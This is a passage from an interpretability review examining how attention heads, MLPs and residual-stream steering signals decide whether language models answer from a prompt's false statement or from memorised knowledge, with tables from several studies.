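| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

In every model, fixing the entropy neurons had a larger overall effect than fixing about nine in ten random groups of neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt and so favour memorised answers. The table supports the claim about copying better than the claim about memory. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, fixing the entropy neurons changed fewer memorised answers to the prompt's answer than fixing random neurons did. In four of the models, most of the extra copying replaced answers that had come from neither the prompt nor memory.

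We should also expect the effect to be small, because a neuron whose output the unembedding matrix maps to zero can affect the logits only through the final rescaling. Apart from any bias terms, the rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so the top token stays the same. Since the models always chose the top token, the few changes probably came from the small part of each neuron's output that does reach the logits directly.

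The results depend heavily on the value that replaces a neuron's activity. In Llama 3, setting neurons to their average activity changed the source of the answer in only 0.5% of prompts, while setting the same neurons to about three standard deviations above average changed it in 99.5%. The higher figure could easily reflect general damage to the model from such a large change in activity.

### MLPs that supply the memorised answer

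Earlier MLPs matter more. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that accept both text and images. Each prompt began with false statements in text, then either named a person, building or artwork or showed a picture of it, and finally asked a question about it. The researchers kept only cases where the model could identify the picture and knew the true answer. These are the percentages of memorised answers for two of the questions:

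| Model | Artist: named | Artist: pictured | Building's country: named | Building's country: pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0 | 52.2 | 21.8 | 34.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.9 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 98.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The three smaller models gave the memorised answer much more often when they saw a picture of the artwork than when they read its title. To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues removed the MLPs' contributions at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. They measured the change in

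$$M = \log P(\text{memorised answer}) - \log P(\text{prompt's answer})$$

With pictures, removing these MLPs moved the models strongly towards the prompt's answer. The largest effects came from early layers in Qwen and Gemma and from layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. With names, removing the MLPs had much less effect.

The MLPs might always contribute less for named subjects, or attention to the false statement might be suppressing them. To test this, the researchers blocked the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement in every layer from the first up to a chosen one. For named subjects, this shifted the models strongly towards the memorised answer. The researchers then repeated the block while restoring the MLPs' outputs at the subject to their values from the normal run. Most of the shift disappeared, so attention had acted largely by changing the MLPs' outputs.

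Suppose that *M* is −4 in the normal run and rises to 1 when we block attention, but only to −3 if we also restore the MLPs' outputs. Attention then causes the whole shift of 5, but 4 of the 5 points pass through the MLPs. (These numbers are invented, because the paper shows its margins only in graphs.)

The restored outputs could have moved the answer back either by suppressing the true answer or by supplying the false one, since *M* measures only the difference between the two. Suppression is the better explanation. If the MLPs had been supplying much of the false answer, removing them should have pushed the model towards the memorised answer for named subjects, but Paraselli and colleagues found that these subjects were relatively unaffected.

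For pictures, blocking attention had little effect. The researchers argue that a model needs more layers to work out what a picture shows, so the false statement can't suppress the MLPs in time. They tested this by copying the vectors at the picture's tokens from a late layer into the first layer of a new run. The rate of memorised answers then fell close to that for named subjects. The models also gave more memorised answers about named subjects when a picture replaced the name in the false statement, as expected if suppression depends on an early match between the statement and the question.

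Removing early MLPs at a picture's tokens may also stop the model from recognising the picture, which would weaken recall for a different reason. The mechanism doesn't cover every fact, either. For birth years, removing the MLPs didn't shift the model towards the prompt's answer, whether the subject was named or pictured.

The experiments with names show that a head can influence a conflict at the subject's position, long before the model produces an answer. Scores that measure only what a head adds at the last position would miss this influence. A recall head in a later layer could also appear to lose its role because it receives less of the memorised answer. However, Paraselli and colleagues blocked all the heads in each layer together, so we don't know how many of them carry the suppressing signal or whether they have other functions.

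*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) also gives MLPs an important role in explaining why models make false statements even when a retrieved document contains the right information. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Sun, Zang and colleagues identified two causes and confirmed them with interventions: copying heads fail to retain the context they have attended to, and MLPs add so much memorised knowledge that it overrides the context.

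This fits the results for pictures, where the MLPs continued to supply the memorised answer despite a false statement in the prompt. It also means we can't tell from a wrong answer alone which component failed, because a weak copying head and an overactive MLP can produce the same logit difference.

### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to control which answer wins without selecting heads or MLPs. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo 2 1B. Each of their 7,642 examples, covering 27 relations, had one sentence that made a false claim about the subject and another that used the false answer in an unrelated way. In one example, the first sentence placed Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas, and the second said that the Americas had become a popular source of heirloom seeds for gardeners.

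They averaged the model's internal vectors for each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the result to the residual stream should move the model between recall and copying:

$$v = \mu_{\text{unrelated}} - \mu_{\text{false claim}} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α makes a false claim look more like an unrelated sentence, which should favour recall. A negative α does the opposite and should favour copying.

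Copying was easier to induce than recall. It needed a strength of −3, compared with +30 for recall. It worked when the researchers changed the vector at the subject, the false answer or the last token, whereas recall returned only when they changed the vector at the false answer. Inducing copying also did little harm to fluency, while restoring recall made the text much less predictable.

It isn't clear that steering towards copying succeeded more often than steering towards recall. On questions from the PopQA dataset, steering towards recall raised the share of memorised answers from almost zero to a peak of 66% in Gemma, 74% in T5Gemma and 25% in OLMo. For copying, a figure caption gives peaks of 34%, 46% and 15%, but the main text describes nearly identical figures for Gemma and OLMo as their recall rates before steering.

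Farahani and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Because the false answer is already in the prompt, inducing copying only requires strengthening an existing route. Restoring recall requires first breaking the model's attention to the false answer, and the memorised answer must then win with a weaker signal. When they steered Gemma towards recall at the false answer's token, later layers attended less to that token and more to the subject, and the memorised answer overtook the false one. The MLPs' contribution rose only slightly, and the evidence for this rise was weak.

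The prompts may have exaggerated the difference, because their instructions were to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use the model's own knowledge only if it wasn't. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped the results. Recall isn't always harder to induce with other methods. On capitals, PH3 was slightly better at restoring recall than at inducing copying.

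The intervention strengths also limit what we can infer about normal processing. Setting α to 1 or −1 shifts the vector by the average difference between the two kinds of sentence, which was too weak to change the answers. At +30, the intervention may prevent later heads from reading the false answer. The result shows that attention to this word is important, but not that the model normally uses this vector to choose a source.

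### A control signal in the residual stream

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) present a more selective method, SpARE, in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They first found that a simple classifier could use the residual stream at the last position to tell prompts whose context contradicted the model's memory from prompts whose context agreed with it. The classifier worked best in the middle layers.

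SpARE works with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream. It compares conflict prompts that the model answered from memory with those that it answered from the context, and selects the features whose strengths are most informative about the source. To steer towards memory, it weakens the features associated with context and strengthens those associated with memory:

$$h' = h + \alpha\left(\sum_i \max(m_i - z_i,\,0)\,f_i - \sum_j \min(z_j,\,c_j)\,f_j\right)$$

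Here *z* is a feature's current strength and *f* is its direction. The sum over *i* covers memory features, whose average strength in memorised answers is $m_i$, and the sum over *j* covers context features, whose average strength in contextual answers is $c_j$. For example, if a memory feature has strength 1 and its average is 4, SpARE adds 3. If a context feature has strength 3 and its average is 5, SpARE subtracts only 3, which removes the feature without making its strength negative.

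Zhao and colleagues edited only the last position, in several middle layers. In Gemma 2 9B, they changed less than 0.05% of the available features. These are the percentages of answers from the intended source on NQ-Swap:

| Model | Memory: before | Memory: after | Context: before | Context: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
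| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 73.8 |

SpARE raised memory use by 18 to 22 points and context use by 28 to 35, so copying was again easier to induce than recall from memory, this time without an instruction to copy. The edit had to both remove the unwanted features and add the wanted ones. With removal alone, the models gave neither answer, and with addition alone, the results were worse than with no steering.

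Farahani and colleagues concluded that the last token is too late to restore recall, but SpARE restored it in many cases by editing only that position. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing directions. SpARE selects features according to which source the model actually used, while Farahani and colleagues' vector reflects whether the context is relevant. The last position may therefore contain a usable signal that their vector doesn't capture.

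Minder and colleagues (2025) describe an even simpler signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. According to Farahani and colleagues' summary, Minder's team fine-tuned models on a task of choosing between the context and prior knowledge, then found a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer that works as a continuous control for how much the model relies on the context.

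A one-dimensional subspace is a line through the space of possible vectors. If *u* is a vector of length one along that line, $u^\top h$ is the model's current position on it. To move the position to a new value *s* and leave everything else in the vector unchanged, we would use

$$h' = h + (s - u^\top h)\,u$$

One number can thus influence the choice between sources without containing either answer. Heads still matter, because information about a conflict elsewhere in the prompt can reach the last position only through attention. Heads must therefore help to put the signal there, and later heads may also respond to it.

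### How a signal could change a shared head's role

A signal of this kind could explain how a head with fixed weights favours memory on one prompt and context on another. In Li and colleagues' hand-built model, the layer-two head's score for position *j* is $x_j^\top W_{QK}\,x_N$, where $x_N$ is the vector at the last position. Adding *t* times a direction *u* to that vector changes the score by

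$$\Delta\text{score}_j = t\,x_j^\top W_{QK}\,u$$

Suppose the QK circuit responds to *u* by adding *t* to the score of the prompt's answer and subtracting *t* from the score of the subject. With the earlier values (*T* = 20, $C_1$ = 4, $C_2$ = 2 and $C_3$ = $C_4$ = 10), the shared head produces these logits:

| Control signal *t* | Prompt's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.83 | 0.92 |
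| −1.5 | 1.92 | 5.23 |
| −3 | 0.16 | 8.78 |

At −1.5, the head still supports both answers, but the one it supports more strongly has changed. At −3, it supports almost nothing except the memorised answer, so it would look like a head that had switched from context to memory. A signal from upstream could therefore reconcile the switching and simultaneous readings of CP superposition, because the strength of the signal would determine which reading seemed to fit.

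The same signal would also work on separate heads. If *t* = −3 changes the scores in a copying head and a recall head by the same amounts, the prompt's answer gets a logit of 1.25 and the memorised answer 8.87. A control signal is therefore no evidence that heads are shared. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure what individual heads do after steering. Farahani and colleagues reported the largest attention weight among all heads, which doesn't show whether any particular head changes its role.

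Gemma would be a good model for testing this. Steering towards recall worked best at layer 6 of what is probably an instruction-tuned version of the model that Li and colleagues studied. Their four heads are in layers 8, 9, 13 and 15. Researchers could steer at layer 6 and measure how much each of these heads takes from "Beijing" and from the first "France". If head (9, 3) took less from "Beijing" and more from "France", the steering signal would be changing that head's role. If the head's contributions stayed the same while the answer changed, the signal would be acting through other components.

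### What predicts the winner

According to Li and colleagues' rule, the prompt's answer wins when $e^{C_1}C_3$ exceeds $e^{C_2}C_4$. We can take logarithms and include the control signal:

$$C_1 + t + \ln C_3 \;>\; C_2 - t + \ln C_4$$

More training on a fact should raise $C_4$, $C_2$ or both, and so favour memory. Jeripity Venkata tested a similar prediction on five recent models, using 450 PopQA questions and Wikipedia page views as a measure of popularity.

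When a prompt gave only a false statement and the question, four of the models followed the statement at least 94% of the time, however popular the subject was. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, and followed it less often for popular subjects (72.0%) than for obscure ones (94.7%). Popularity mattered more when the models had first answered the question from memory and then received the false statement in the next turn. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false statement in this condition. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions, in which the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge:

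| Model | Obscure subject | Popular subject | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model and found that each additional unit of log-popularity reduced the odds of following the false statement by 31 to 40%. With natural logarithms, one unit is about a 2.7-fold increase in page views. The coefficient for Claude is −0.391, so ten times as many page views would reduce the odds by about 59%. The result for Gemini is less certain, because it was no longer significant when the analysis treated answers from neither source as a separate category.

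This trend is compatible with Li and colleagues' rule. If $C_4$ grows as a power of popularity, ln $C_4$ rises linearly with log-popularity. With random variation in the other terms, this rise could produce a gradual fall in the odds of following the context.

However, the regressions didn't control for whether a model had memorised the answer. The models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly when given no false statement, so some of the effect may come from obscure facts they had never learned. The models' first answers were also part of the conversation when the conflict arose. An induction head could copy such an answer from the earlier turn, much as GPT-2 XL copied "Paris" from a true statement in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The results therefore don't isolate the conflict between the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights.

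Instructions had a larger effect than popularity. When told to use only the document, the models almost always followed the false statement. Telling them to use their own knowledge reduced how often they did so by 29 to 94 percentage points, whereas the largest difference between obscure and popular subjects was about 31 points. Under this instruction, the models still relied more on memory for popular subjects, so the two effects can combine.

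The rule fits the effect of instructions only if something changes the attention scores. The model's weights, the fact and the false statement are the same under both instructions, so $C_3$ and $C_4$ can't change. A signal like *t* could account for the difference, but the study used models through an online interface, which gave no access to their internal vectors.

Fouilhé and colleagues found equally large effects from small changes in wording. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended with a question followed by "A:", but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Further training after pretraining also changed how much models relied on memory. It reduced memorised answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised them by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

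Some of their other results are hard to explain with fixed coefficients:

- **Repetition:** A second copy of the false statement brought the share of answers from the prompt to between 85 and 97% in every Pythia model. The prompt then contains the false capital twice and the country three times, instead of once and twice. If every mention counted equally, this would raise the false capital's attention relative to the country's by only a third, and would change the answer only where the two sides were already close.
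- **Order:** In Pythia-2.8B, 92.5% of answers came from the prompt when unrelated text separated the false statement from the question, but only 40.7% did when the same text came before both. The rule has no term for order, so it predicts the same winner in each case.
- **Negation:** Changing the statement to say that London is *not* the capital had little effect on the smallest Pythia model, but reduced answers of "London" by 42 points in the largest. A rule that only matches and copies tokens would treat both statements in much the same way.

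One finding does fit the theory. According to Jeripity Venkata, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that adding context made six models fail to use a memorised fact in more than 60% of cases, even if the context was irrelevant. In the hand-built head, irrelevant text reduces the subject's share of attention. Extending a recall prompt from 20 to 200 tokens lowers the right answer's logit from 2.80 to 0.36, although no other answer becomes stronger.

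### How much of the outcome depends on heads

None of these studies gives a percentage for the heads' share of a conflict's outcome. The closest estimate comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who used factual prompts without a conflict. Leaving aside components that suppressed the right answer, heads supplied about 70% of its direct support and MLPs about 30%. These figures are a reasonable guide to which components write the final answer, but not to which ones determine it, because MLPs supply some of the information that heads retrieve, and Paraselli and colleagues found that heads in turn influence what those MLPs add.

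In the invented example with *M*, we could credit attention with all 5 points of the shift or the MLPs with 4 of them. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the effect needs both. Similarly, a large effect from changing a head doesn't show that heads alone settle the answer. Reversing head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b changed most answers, but steering the residual stream or rewording the question can do the same.

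Attention heads are indispensable because only attention can bring the prompt's answer to the last position, and they probably provide most of the direct support for whichever answer wins. But the evidence doesn't justify attributing most of the choice between the answers to them. MLPs affect how strongly the memorised answer competes, and changing the prompt's wording can reverse the result even though the heads' weights stay the same.
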